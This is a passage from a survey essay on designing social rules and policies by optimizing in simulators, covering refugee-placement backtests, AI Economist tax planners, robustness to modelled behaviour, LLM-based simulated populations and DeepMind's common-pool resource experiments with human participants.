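estimated employment rate = Σ(Yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ).

Both sums run over these refugees. Yᵢ is 1 if refugee i found a job and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that the old procedure would send refugee i to the place where they were sent. Dividing by πᵢ gives more weight to refugees in places that received few people. A related method, augmented IPW, starts with the model's predictions for everyone and corrects them using its errors on the matching refugees. If the placement probabilities are right, the corrected estimate is right on average even if the model is bad.

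The drawback is noise. If 1,000 refugees were spread evenly across 43 places, only about 23 would have gone to the algorithm's choice by chance. At an employment rate of 34%, the 95% confidence interval for 23 people is about 19 percentage points in either direction. Narrowing that to 2 points in either direction would take more than 90,000 refugees. Bastani and colleagues describe this as the most dangerous amount of data, because it is enough to train a convincing model but too little to show that the model is wrong.

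Bansak and colleagues applied both methods to the 2018 placements and to new placements for everyone who arrived through a large resettlement agency in 2016. Actual employment was about 34% in both groups. The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. "Pooled" means the researchers treated all places with less than 1% of the refugees as a single place.

| Placements | Model's own estimate | IPW | Augmented IPW |
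|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 placements | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| 2018 placements, pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| New placements | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| New placements, pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |

Bansak and colleagues report 30 estimates of this kind across all their variants. All are positive, ranging from 1.6 to 20.7 points, but six of the intervals extend below zero. The estimates are not independent evidence, because they are based on the same refugees, but they still make a real gain more likely than not.

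The intervals are too wide to support Bansak and colleagues' firm conclusion that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. For the 2018 placements, even the narrowest interval without pooling runs from 1.1 to 20.6 points, so the model's estimate of 13.2 could be several times too high or somewhat too low. The estimates also assume that officials placed refugees without regard to their job prospects, and that one refugee's placement doesn't affect another's chance of a job. The second assumption could fail if the algorithm sent many people with similar skills to the same town.

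The researchers suggest that regularization protected their models by shrinking the predicted differences between places, so the models underestimated the gains from good placement. The opposite happened in the example with towns A and B. The original model's own estimate of the gain from the 2018 placements is 39%, less than the false 60% in the artificial data, so the boosted trees in the two studies may have been regularized to different degrees.

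A field trial can avoid most of these problems. Switzerland has been testing the lab's tool, GeoMatch, in a randomized trial since 2020. According to Stanford University, about half of the asylum seekers in the pilot get a recommendation meant to maximize their employment prospects after three years, and officials place the rest in the traditional way. Every participant provides information for the comparison. With 1,000 people in each group and employment around 34%, the confidence interval for the difference would extend only about 4 percentage points in each direction.

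In AlgorithmWatch's *IPL Algorithm for Refugee Integration* (2023, last updated March 2024), the Swiss minister Beat Jans still describes the rise in employment as a prediction by ETH Zurich. The 2026 reply by Bansak and colleagues uses the American records, not the Swiss trial. J-PAL's *A Data-Driven Approach to Refugee Integration* also treats the backtests as a sign of potential that a randomized trial would have to confirm.

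### Agent-based models fitted to data

Designers who calibrate an agent-based model, search it for norms and report the winning norms' score from the same model are using model-based evaluation. De Bufala and Kant did this with the French labour market, since both unemployment rates they compared come from the model that produced the winning policy. The most similar papers in the survey are 13 that used structural models, such as models of queues or epidemics, which also represent how a system works instead of just fitting a curve.

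The drug dose example applies directly here. The Lucas critique implies that a model can reproduce past statistics and still mispredict what happens under new rules. Refitting the model to other years with similar rules would probably repeat the error.

The 60% figure from refugee matching does not carry over to the French search, which set only ten numbers. Refugee matching makes a separate decision for each of 1,000 people, which gives an optimizer many chances to exploit random errors in the fitted model. But having few choices does not protect against a wrong model, as the drug example shows with only one number to choose. An agent-based model may also extrapolate better than a fitted line if its rules of behaviour are right, because it includes reasons people would react to a change.

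The IPW check is harder to apply to rules such as tax codes. It worked for refugees because the old procedure had already sent similar people to many different places. A country usually has one tax code at a time, so no group of taxpayers has lived under the winning code by chance. Where towns or schools set their own rules, some may have used a rule close to the winning one, but they rarely chose their rules at random.

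A designer could instead reuse Bastani and colleagues' idea as a placebo test. The designer would generate data from an artificial society in which none of the candidate norms has any effect, calibrate the agent-based model to those data, and run the usual search. Any gain the search finds would be false. The artificial society should follow different behavioural rules from the model, because otherwise the test would show only the effect of noise.

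### Corrections for the selection

Besides shrinkage and cross-fitting, statisticians can correct the winner's estimate by finding the true value that would make its observed score typical of a winner. Suppose two norms each have an estimated benefit with a standard error of 1, and the winner scored 2.0. The corrected estimate for the winner is about 1.7 if the other norm scored 1.0, but only about 0.9 if the other norm scored 1.5, because luck is more likely to have decided a close result.

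Bastani and colleagues point out that such corrections assume the estimates are right on average before the selection. That is true when a government tries a few norms on randomly chosen groups and compares the average results, but not when the scores come from a wrong simulator. The drug example has no noise to correct, so such a correction would leave the prediction of 0.995 unchanged.

Another option is to search for a rule whose benefit real data can confirm. The search can maximize the chance that IPW will find a statistically significant improvement, rather than the expected gain, or it can group similar options so that more past cases match the new rule. Bansak and colleagues did a simple version of this grouping when they pooled small places. Pooling narrowed most of the intervals, but a rule chosen this way may give up some of the possible gain.

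### Training a simulator on its weak points

Designers could also try to build simulators that are harder to exploit. The usual way to fit a simulator is to minimize its average prediction error on past data. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose to minimize the largest error in the value of any policy:

min over M̂ of max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|.

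Here M is the real system, M̂ is the simulator, and V_π is the total reward that policy π earns in each. If the largest gap between these two rewards across policies is small, a search in the simulator cannot find a policy that does well there and badly in reality. When the search is over norms, this gap is the simulator's contribution to the error bound e. The norm that scores highest is guaranteed to have a true value within 2e of the best norm's.

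Checking every policy is impossible, so the method works in rounds:

1. Fit a simulator to the available data from the real system.
2. Train a second program, the critic, to detect where simulated steps differ from real ones.
3. Train a policy whose only goal is to reach situations where the critic finds large errors.
4. Run this policy in the real system, add the new data, and refit the simulator.

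Dann and colleagues prove that the largest gap in value is at most a constant times the total error such an error-seeking policy can accumulate. The constant depends on how sharply a policy's value changes between similar situations.

In tests on simulated pendulums and robots, the method reduced prediction error in sensitive situations, such as a foot hitting the ground, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 on five tasks compared with ordinary fitting. For the pendulum, average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while error in sensitive situations fell from 0.178 to 0.081. The ordinary simulators in this test learned only from data with few sensitive situations, so some of the improvement must come from the extra data.

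In a fairer comparison, Dann and colleagues gave both methods a million steps in the real environment, with each method collecting data in its own way. They then trained new policies only in the finished simulators. Policies from the new method's simulators came close to the best real performance on all four tasks, while those from the ordinary simulators failed on three.

The "real" environment in all these tests was a physics program that can restart after every fall. In a society, the fourth step would mean imposing rules because the simulator predicts their effects badly. If a tax simulator were most wrong about a 100% tax, the method would require trying that tax. A designer could limit the search to rules that are acceptable to try, but then the guarantee would cover only those rules.

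### Small experiments with a wrong simulator

In *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) assume that the simulator was right when it was calibrated but that the world has changed since. An operator runs many similar units, such as shops, and must decide whether and how to collect new data. The researchers compare four strategies: keeping the simulator's original policy, refitting the simulator to the data the current policy produces, trying other actions on any unit at any time, and running randomized experiments on a sample of units for a fixed period.

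If nothing has changed, no strategy beats the original policy. But refitting may not reveal a change, because the data contain results only for actions the operator takes. For example, a shop that always orders 20 sandwiches and sells them all can't tell from its sales whether it could have sold 40.

Parikh and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can grow with the square of time. In their example, an action the operator never takes improves by D each period and overtakes the usual action in period T₀. By the final period T, the operator has lost at least D((T + 1 − T₀)/2)² − D/4 compared with the best fixed plan. With D = 1 and T₀ = 10, the loss is about 400 for T = 49 and about 1,600 for T = 89. Refitting the simulator more often does not change this loss.

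The experiments have a budget for lost value. Before each one, the operator uses the latest version of the simulator to predict how much value the test would lose, and runs it only if that loss fits the budget. The expected real loss stays within the budget if the simulator is right. Errors in the simulator can add to the loss by at most the number of tested units times an amount that grows with those errors. A small budget also limits what the operator can learn, since detecting a hidden change requires trying actions that would lose value if nothing had changed.

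Parikh and colleagues tested the strategies on a simulated fleet of vending machines where demand shifted after calibration. When unsold stock cost little, no strategy beat the original policy by more than a few percent. When unsold stock was expensive, and demand shifted at only a few machines in a way hidden from the sales data, refitting did best because it used a known relationship between sales and the type of demand to infer the current mix from ordinary sales. When demand shifted at many machines, randomized experiments did best in most cases, although a method that keeps trying other actions on all machines did better when the shift was very slow.

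A city could use this approach for norms that apply street by street, such as parking charges. It would test a new charge on a few randomly chosen streets and use the results to correct its simulator. The theory assumes that what happens on one street doesn't affect the others, which is false if drivers avoid the test streets by parking around the corner. A national tax has no separate units to compare. If one region tried a much higher rate, some people could move their income to another.

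## Changing how the simulated agents behave

Designers can use simulation alone to test how much a winning rule depends on their assumptions about behaviour. They change how the simulated agents behave and score the same rule again. If a small change in the agents makes the rule score badly, there is little reason to expect it to work with people. A rule that still scores well may fail in a real society, because people may differ from every simulated population.

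### Workers who respond to taxes

The honest agents in Montes and Sierra's tax model pay their taxes in full whatever the tax rate. By contrast, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates an economy in which workers react to taxes. Four or ten workers move around a grid, where they gather wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses for coins. Some earn more per house than others. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, a planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue goes back to all workers in equal shares.

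The workers and the planner are neural networks that learn by reinforcement learning. A worker maximizes its utility,

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L,

where C is the number of coins it owns and L is the labour it has done. The parameter η, which economists call risk aversion, determines how quickly extra coins lose their value as a worker gets richer. The planner maximizes equality times productivity. Productivity is the workers' total income, and equality is 1 − G × n/(n − 1), where G is the Gini index and n the number of workers. Equality is therefore 1 if everyone owns the same and 0 if one worker owns everything.

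The simulated workers learned to work less when taxes took more of their earnings. High earners also learned to shift income between years so that more of it was taxed at low rates. Even so, the planner's taxes scored over 12% higher than those set by Saez's method with four workers, and 8.6% higher with ten.

Zheng and colleagues write that their framework does not suffer from the Lucas critique, since the workers adapt to whatever the planner does. This solves only part of the problem, because the workers adapt by maximizing a formula the designers wrote, and people who value money or effort differently will adapt differently. The scores also come from the end of training, so they measure how the taxes work on the same workers the planner learned with. The best taxes varied from map to map in ways Zheng and colleagues could not explain intuitively. They took this as evidence that the planner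 adapts well, but close adaptation to one economy can also make a rule fragile in another. They say the results are not ready for real-world policy.

### A small error about the workers

In *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023) tested how the AI Economist's taxes work on different workers. They trained a planner with four workers whose risk aversion was 0.23, then scored its taxes, as equality times productivity, on workers with higher or lower risk aversion. They also tested the taxes on noisy workers, which were rewarded in training for acting more randomly. For comparison, they trained other planners on some of the changed populations.

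| Taxes | η = 0.11 | η = 0.19 | η = 0.23 | η = 0.27 | Noisy | Very noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 527 | 427 | 326 | 162 | 248 | 112 |
| US federal rates of 2018 | 637 | 497 | 335 | 150 | 270 | 121 |
| Saez formula | 597 | 487 | 381 | 189 | 265 | 127 |
| Planner trained at 0.11 | 683 | 506 | 253 | 140 | 255 | 129 |
| Planner trained at 0.19 | 665 | 543 | 308 | 82 | 256 | 131 |
| Planner trained at 0.23 | 628 | 515 | 386 | 123 | 267 | 129 |
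| Planner trained at 0.27 | 603 | 477 | 339 | 137 | 266 | 129 |

The planner trained on workers with a risk aversion of 0.23 scored 386 on those workers, slightly ahead of the Saez formula. On workers with a risk aversion of 0.27, it scored 123, compared with 189 for the Saez formula and 162 for no taxes.

The fall from 386 to 123 overstates how badly the planner did, because every tax scores lower when workers care less about extra coins. Even without taxes, the score halves. Raising η from 0.23 to 0.27 is also a larger change than it looks. An extra coin is worth C^(−η) to a worker with C coins, so a worker with 1,000 coins values the next one 24% less, but dislikes effort as much as before.

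Another reason not to blame the wrong assumption for the whole failure is that a planner with the right assumption also did badly. Trained and tested on workers with a risk aversion of 0.27, it scored only 137, which was 52 points below the Saez formula. The planner trained at 0.23 trailed the formula by 66 points, but the 14-point difference between the two planners is within the reported margins of error. Reinforcement learning probably just worked badly in this economy.

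The other rows are better evidence that a small error about behaviour matters. The planner trained at 0.19 had the best score of all on its own workers, 543. On workers with a risk aversion of 0.23, it scored 308, slightly below the score with no taxes and far below the 386 that was possible. The planner trained at 0.11 also came first on its own workers but scored worse than no taxes at 0.23.

The direction of the error matters. Planners that learned with workers more risk-averse than the ones they later taxed always did better than no taxes, but planners that learned with less risk-averse workers did worse than no taxes in five of six cases. This may be because workers who want money badly keep working under taxes that make others stop. A designer who is unsure how eagerly people work could therefore search for tax policies using somewhat reluctant simulated workers, though this pattern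 comes from a single simulated economy.

All these scores are also somewhat inflated. Zhao and colleagues ran nine evaluations per method and dropped the worst six because some runs failed to stabilize. If the results of single runs are normally distributed, the best three of nine average about one standard deviation above the mean. Keeping only the best runs therefore favours methods whose results vary a lot. A designer who trained one planner and adopted its taxes could expect a lower score than the one in the table.

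### Training against unhelpful responses

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to train the planner on workers who respond in a plausible but unhelpful way. A small game in their paper, recast here as a choice between two taxes, shows why this can help. Tax A scores 100 if people respond in the way that is best for them, but only 50 if they respond in a way that earns them 1% less. Tax B scores 99 in both cases. An ordinary search chooses A because its best score is one point higher, even though a slight miscalculation by taxpayers would halve that score.

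The cautious planner instead solves

max over taxes of ( min over responses in X_ε of the score ).

X_ε is the set of responses in which no worker could gain more than ε by switching to a single fixed alternative. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a suitable ε, this set includes the responses of workers whose utility differs slightly from the assumed formula, who do not quite maximize their utility, or who consider the long-term effects of their behaviour.

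Finding the worst response in this set is generally intractable for a computer. Zhao and colleagues prove that in one class of games, called smooth games, an efficient algorithm can come within a fixed factor of it. The tax simulation is too complex for that algorithm, so they used a practical approximation without the guarantee. During the planner's training, each worker maximizes

(λ × own utility − planner's score) / (1 + λ).

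λ starts at 20, so a worker initially gives its own utility 20 times as much weight as harming the planner. The program keeps adjusting λ to control how much utility the workers sacrifice.

This planner scored 375 at 0.23 and 164 at 0.27. That was 11 points lower than the ordinary planner where the ordinary planner's assumption was right, and 41 points higher where the assumption was wrong, enough to match having no taxes but not the Saez formula. Zhao and colleagues claim that their method comes within the standard error of the best result on every type of worker. Their figures support the equivalent claim for a simpler four-player game with random payoffs, but in the tax simulation they support it only at 0.23. The next table shows the percentage by which three kinds of taxes fell short of the best score in the comparison.

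| Taxes | η = 0.11 | η = 0.19 | η = 0.23 | η = 0.27 | Noisy | Very noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner trained at 0.23 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 35 | 1 | 4 |
| Planner trained on unhelpful responses | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Saez formula | 13 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Training on unhelpful responses removed the worst failure, but the average shortfall was about 5% and the largest was 13%, the same as for the Saez formula. Zhao and colleagues used workers with a risk aversion of 0.27 to choose ε and to pick the best 9 of 15 trained planners, so the score of 164 does not come from a fully independent test, and the comparison slightly favours the new method.

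### Why simpler taxes held up better

Zhao and colleagues suggest that static taxes may be more robust than taxes that a planner keeps changing. The fixed US rates beat the planner trained at 0.23 on three of the six populations, and having no taxes beat it on one. These leads were small except at 0.27, so the evidence for static taxes comes mostly from that population. Even there, static taxes did not always do well, since the US rates did worse than no taxes.

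There are still good reasons to expect the pattern. Nobody had optimized the US rates in this simulator, so they weren't chosen for exploiting its errors. They also stay the same in an unfamiliar economy. The learned planner is a neural network that sets new rates every year based on the state of the economy, and it may set almost any rates in situations it wasn't trained on.

Unlike fixed tax rates, the rates from the Saez formula depend on the distribution of incomes and how incomes respond to taxation, and a designer can measure both in the population that will pay the tax. But measuring them may not be enough. In the simulated economy of *The AI Economist*, the formula scored best with a responsiveness of about 3, although a standard regression estimated the workers' responsiveness at about 0.87. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to trade between workers, which the formula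 ignores. They used the best-scoring value in their comparisons, so their Saez taxes were partly optimized in the simulator.

### Unfamiliar droughts and unfamiliar simulators

Engineers have a similar problem when they design rules for how much water a reservoir should release, given the season, the forecast and the amount in storage. *Bootstrap aggregation and cross-validation methods to reduce overfitting in reservoir policy search* notes that computer searches tend to fit such rules to the particular floods and droughts in the data. It proposes two techniques from machine learning. In cross-validation, the engineer searches for rules using part of the data and chooses among them by their scores on the rest. In bootstrap aggregation, the engineer repeats the search on many resampled versions of the data and combines the resulting rules. In tests on Folsom Reservoir in California, cross-validation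 and some forms of bootstrap aggregation produced rules that balanced water supply and flood risk better on new data, with the same amount of computation.

*How do the properties of training scenarios influence the robustness of reservoir operating policies...* (Cohen, Zeff and Herman, 2021) examines which scenarios to use when searching for reservoir operating rules. The researchers simulated three large reservoirs in northern California under 97 climate projections for 2070 to 2100. They searched for rules with 34 adjustable numbers, scoring them on flood control, water supply, stored water, hydropower and the flow out of the Sacramento–San Joaquin delta. They used 50 of the projections for the search and kept the other 47 for testing.

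They also calculated each projection's room for improvement, meaning how much the engineers could improve on the existing rules if they knew that future in advance. Rules found using the 13 search projections with the most room for improvement did better in wet test futures than rules found using 37 wet and dry projections with less room. In the test futures with the most room for improvement, the rules from those 13 projections did about as well as rules found using all 50.

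The equivalent for a designer of norms would be to search for norms in simulated societies where the existing rules work badly, rather than only adding more societies. The comparison is limited because people may change their behaviour in response to a new rule, while rain does not depend on how an engineer runs a reservoir. Held-out climates test how a rule performs under uncertain conditions, but a designer also needs to test a tax against different ways people might react to it.

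Roboticists have gone further and tested controllers in a simulator that wasn't used to train them. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for a humanoid robot in three physics simulators at once and tested them in a fourth. The controllers had to imitate 14 recorded movements, and an attempt failed if the body strayed more than half a metre from its target position on average. Training in three simulators raised the success rate in the fourth by 52.8% compared with training in one of them. The controllers also worked on a real robot without further training.

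Lei and colleagues prove that a mixture of simulators has a smaller sim-to-real gap than any single simulator, provided that some mixture is closer to reality than each simulator alone. This condition is plausible for physics simulators whose errors differ, but less so for simulated economies that all leave out the same reactions, such as taking informal work.

### Workers played by language models

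Newer simulations use language models instead of hand-written formulas for behaviour. In *LLM Economist*, each of 100 workers is Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, prompted with a short biography. One biography describes a 32-year-old founder of a technology firm who resents high taxes as a penalty on success. At every step, the worker receives information about its income and taxes and outputs the number of hours it will work. A second language model, the planner, receives the scores of earlier tax schedules and can change each of seven tax rates by up to 20 percentage points per simulated year. The score is the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's income before tax.

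The planner's taxes scored 93% higher than current US rates. The researchers then systematically searched similar tax schedules and found one that scored 114% higher than the US rates. Both figures come from the simulated population used in the search.

The workers' skills follow American income data from 2023, and the simulated incomes closely match the real distribution. But income data don't show how people change their hours when a tax changes. The workers' attitudes to taxes come partly from the biographies, and these attitudes directly affect the score. A language model judges whether each worker is satisfied with the tax system, and a dissatisfied worker loses a lot of utility. For one typical worker, the planner's final taxes removed almost all of this penalty. Some of the 93% gain therefore probably comes from pleasing the characters in the biographies, and different biographies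 could lead to different taxes. The researchers also warn that a larger or smaller language model could change the results.

### How closely language models resemble people

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeats a large experiment on cooperation, replacing the human participants with language models. About 600 players are connected in a network, and in every round each player either cooperates with all their neighbours or defects against all of them. Two neighbours who cooperate earn 7 points each. If only one cooperates, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator nothing. If both defect, neither earns anything.

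The researchers tried nine openly available models. These produced very different amounts of cooperation, so the researchers continued with a version of Llama 4, which came closest to the human average. As with people, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off. The next table shows the average cooperation rate in per cent, with the standard deviation between players in brackets, in percentage points.

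| Network | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours each, fixed | 36.8 (17.0) | 29.1 (6.9) |
| Two to 16 neighbours, fixed | 40.5 (15.8) | 31.4 (14.8) |
| Four neighbours each, changing every round | 29.2 (20.9) | 23.8 (4.7) |
| Two to 16 neighbours, changing every round | 32.2 (20.9) | 36.1 (8.9) |

The averages were 4 to 9 points off. In three of the four networks, the language-model players also resembled each other far more than people do. A second model had the same fault. Neither varying the randomness of the model's answers nor giving players different personalities helped. The simulated players also reacted differently from people to what their neighbours did in the previous round. Replacing a fifth of them with players who chose at random brought some aspects of the simulation closer to human behaviour, but the remaining players still followed the wrong decision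 rules.

Cooperation was too low in three of these networks and too high in one, so language models are not simply more cooperative than people. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes contradictory findings about cooperation across studies. It also discusses a comparison of artificial respondents with real ones from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. Even where the artificial answers were realistic on average, analyzing them sometimes led to the opposite conclusion from analyzing the real ones. The same instructions could also produce different answers at different times, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

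A model may also need to know people's current opinions to predict how they will change. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compares language models with matched human participants. None of the models could reproduce the participants' starting opinions. Unless they were given these opinions, the models also changed their opinions differently from people. Some models did well when given the real starting opinions. But a long simulation cannot get new human data at every step, so its errors may build up, which the study calls simulation drift. This could matter for a search like the one in *LLM Economist*, whose runs last thousands of steps.

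### The case for language-model populations

Supporters of language-model agents can point out that the alternatives also misrepresent people. Zheng and colleagues criticize older agent-based models for their rigid, improvised rules of behaviour, but the simulated workers in their own model all maximize the same formula. A language model can at least respond to a rule that nobody anticipated, including one written in ordinary language. For example, it may generate an objection to a 100% tax.

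Researchers are also trying to fix the known faults. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) mentions agents based on two-hour interviews with a thousand people instead of invented biographies. *CrowdLLM* (2025) restores some variety by combining a language model's decision with a personal bias that a separate program generates for each simulated person. *CityReal* (2026) adds text to the instructions of simulated city residents and keeps revising it until the population's statistics approach real ones. It penalizes revisions that make individuals implausible or too similar to each other.

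These methods can make a simulated population more realistic, but calibration also optimizes a proxy. If a program revises the agents' instructions until their travel statistics match a city's, the match is no longer evidence that the agents are realistic. That evidence has to come from statistics the program did not use, preferably from a period when the city had different rules.

Simulations can also be useful without being exact. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) reports on work with emergency planners at one institution. The planners valued simulations they could compare with something they knew, question when the results looked wrong, and revise. This mattered more to them than whether the simulated people moved exactly as real people would. Once a simulation had handled ordinary situations well, they also trusted it in new ones.

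This makes sense for planners who want to find problems they overlooked, because they can check each surprise themselves. It is riskier when a program searches for the best rule, since the search may favour unusual rules whose effects the simulation gets wrong.

### Optimizing against stand-ins

The cooperation experiment can illustrate why accuracy on average is not enough for choosing norms. Suppose a language model reproduced the human average of 36.8% exactly but kept its own narrow spread of 6.9 points. If both distributions are roughly normal, about 62 of 625 people would cooperate less than 15% of the time, but probably none or one of 625 simulated players would. Someone searching for the best norms could then conclude that penalties for persistent defectors are a waste of money, and choose norms that fail on those people.

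A search also depends on how strongly the simulated population reacts to a change of rules. To check this, researchers need human data under at least two different rules, and must compare how much behaviour changed as well as how people behaved under each rule.

The closest experiment so far concerns explanations instead of norms. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) wanted to help people recognize text written by AI. A language model wrote hints about what to look for in a text, and readers then decided whether a person or an AI had written it. The researchers collected 21,263 such decisions from 2,452 volunteers and trained a simulator to predict them. They then used reinforcement learning to find hints that would lead the simulated readers to the right answer. For comparison, they built a second simulator in the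 same way from about 21,000 decisions by a language model instructed to act as a human reader.

Finally, they tested the hints on 1,277 new participants. The estimated share of correct answers was:

- 50.2% without hints
- 51.2% with hints from the original language model
- 55.2% with hints optimized for the language-model readers
- 63.8% with hints optimized for the simulator trained on human decisions

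The language-model readers were far too good at the task. With the hints from the first stage of the study, they were right 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for people. Shu and colleagues suspect that the model could already recognize AI-written text, so it needed less help from the hints. *UnexpectedParrots* mentions a similar earlier finding, called hyper-accuracy distortion.

Optimizing for the wrong readers still improved slightly on giving no hints, though only about a third as much as using real human data did. So an unrealistic population does not necessarily lead to a harmful result. Both versions penalized departures from the original language model, which limited how far the search could go, so the experiment does not show what would happen with a stronger search.

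No published study appears to have tested this for norms by optimizing rules on a population of language models and then measuring how people behave under the winning rules. The AI Economist tested its taxes with human participants, but its simulated workers were not language models. A direct test could take the best rules from several stages of the same search and try each set on separate groups of people. If the search overoptimizes, the simulated scores will keep rising in later stages while the scores with people level off or fall.

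## Rules designed in simulation and tested on people

Some rules found in simulation have also worked with people. The strongest results come from Google DeepMind. Its researchers trained neural networks to imitate people playing a game, searched for rules that worked well with these virtual players, and then tested the best ones on new groups of people.

### A pool that players can exhaust

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which four people share a pool of 200 flowers. Each round, a planner offers each player some of the flowers. Players keep part of their offer as earnings and return the rest, which grows by 40% and goes back into the pool. The pool cannot exceed 200 flowers, and it never recovers once it is empty.

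If everyone returns about 71% of their offer (1/1.4), the pool stays full and the group earns 57 flowers a round, or almost 2,300 over 40 rounds. If everyone keeps everything in the first round, the group earns 200 flowers in total and the game ends. Each player is still tempted to keep more than 29% and let the others refill the pool.

The researchers compared their planner with a family of simple rules:

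offer to player i = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ/Σc.

R is the size of the pool, cᵢ is what player i returned in the last round, and w is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the players return 40, 30, 10 and 0 flowers, which grow to a pool of 112. With w = 1, the rule offers everyone 28. With w = 0, it offers them 56, 42, 14 and 0, in proportion to what they returned. The last player then has nothing to return, and so never receives anything again.

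Koster and colleagues built their planner in four steps:

1. They recorded 303 games that people played under simple rules, most of them from this family. They used these to train a prototype planner and recorded another 234 games under it.
2. They trained neural networks to predict how much a player returns, based on the offers, the size of the pool and the game so far. These networks became the virtual players.
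3. They used reinforcement learning to train a new planner with the virtual players. Its goal was to maximize the four players' total earnings over 40 rounds.
4. They picked the version with the highest simulated earnings and tested it on new people.

The first experiment had 640 participants in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each rule. Players did not know how many rounds there would be, and their pay covered only the rounds up to a randomly chosen one, which discouraged them from taking everything near the end.

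| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active | Gini index of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (w = 1) | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed (w = 0.5) | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional (w = 0) | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Trained planner | 65% | 55% | just over 0.2 |

The paper describes the last 55% figure as a share of the games that lasted, but 55% of those games would not be a whole number. Because 55% of all 40 games is exactly 22, the table lists the figure as a share of all games.

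Groups earned about 150% more under the planner than under the proportional rule, the best of the three simple rules, but their games did not last reliably longer. The proportional rule often left a single player in the game, and simulations in the study's preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), suggest that lone players return more than they need to, so the pool stays full but nobody takes much out of it.

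The planner shared the flowers fairly equally when the pool was large and favoured generous players when it was small. When players returned too little, it usually cut them off for one to five rounds, then drew them back in with a generous offer. When the researchers told the planner that the pool was 90% smaller than it really was, its offers became about as unequal as those of the proportional rule.

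### How closely people matched the virtual players

Koster and colleagues compared simulated and human games on total earnings, inequality, the number of active players and the round in which the pool ran out. The human games largely matched the simulated predictions under all four rules. The researchers call the overlap striking, but they show it in plots and don't measure the gap, so readers could miss a moderate error in average earnings.

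Before the first experiment, the researchers had already seen the planner perform well with people in exploratory games, and they had tried out prototypes before that. The experiment used new participants, so luck in the earlier games cannot explain its result. But it does not show how often a planner would succeed when first tested with people after simulation.

### A simple rule that people preferred

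The trained planner is a neural network, so its decisions are hard to explain. Koster and colleagues therefore wrote a simple rule that imitates its main habit of sharing more equally when the pool is fuller. It uses the formula above, but w now depends on the pool:

w = (R/200)ᵏ.

Of the 101 values of k tested on the virtual players, k = 22 gave the highest earnings. With an exponent this high, the rule is almost proportional until the pool is nearly full. A player who returned nothing in the last round gets about 4 flowers if the pool holds 180, 28 if it holds 195, and 50 if it is full. With a lower exponent, excluded players would come back earlier but receive too little to take a useful part in the game.

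In a second experiment, with 40 groups per rule, groups under the planner and groups under the simple rule both earned more than groups under the proportional rule, and their earnings did not differ reliably from each other. Earnings were also shared more equally under the simple rule than under the planner. So the 150% gain in the first experiment is partly due to the weakness of the rules used for comparison. The search still helped produce the simple rule, because the researchers found it by studying the planner.

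The researchers then trained new virtual players on 990 games, including games under the planner and the simple rule, and used them to train a second planner. In a third experiment, with 80 groups per rule, this planner led to higher earnings than the simple rule but again to less equal sharing. The extra data may not explain the earnings result, because the larger experiment could also detect smaller differences. The test statistic for the difference in earnings was 2.35, just above the usual threshold of 1.96 for a reliable difference. With 40 groups per rule, a difference of the same size would give about 1.7, which is below the threshold. The researchers did not test the two planners against each other, so the benefit of retraining remains uncertain.

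Players preferred the simple rule to both planners. They rated it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again. However, players were given a clear description of how the simple rule worked, while the planner's description mentioned only its goal of making everyone as much money as possible. Some of the simple rule's popularity may come from this difference in explanation.

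A fourth experiment tested whether the second planner would stop working once people got used to it. Groups played three games in a row under either this planner or the proportional rule. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner but fell under the proportional rule, even though the instructions for that rule now explained how much players could keep without shrinking the pool. In about 80 rounds, players did not find an easy loophole in the planner, if it had one.

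### Rules that compete for votes

An earlier DeepMind project trained its planner to win votes. In Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, one player in each group of four receives 10 coins every round, and the other three each receive the same amount, which is 10 or fewer. Players can put coins into a common fund, which grows by 60%, and a rule divides the fund among them. After playing ten rounds under each of two rules, they vote on which to use for a few more paid rounds.

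The planner competed with three rules based on political philosophies:

- The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally.
- The libertarian rule pays each player 1.6 times what they put in.
- The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the share of their own coins that they put in, so a poor player who gives everything gets as much as a rich one who does.

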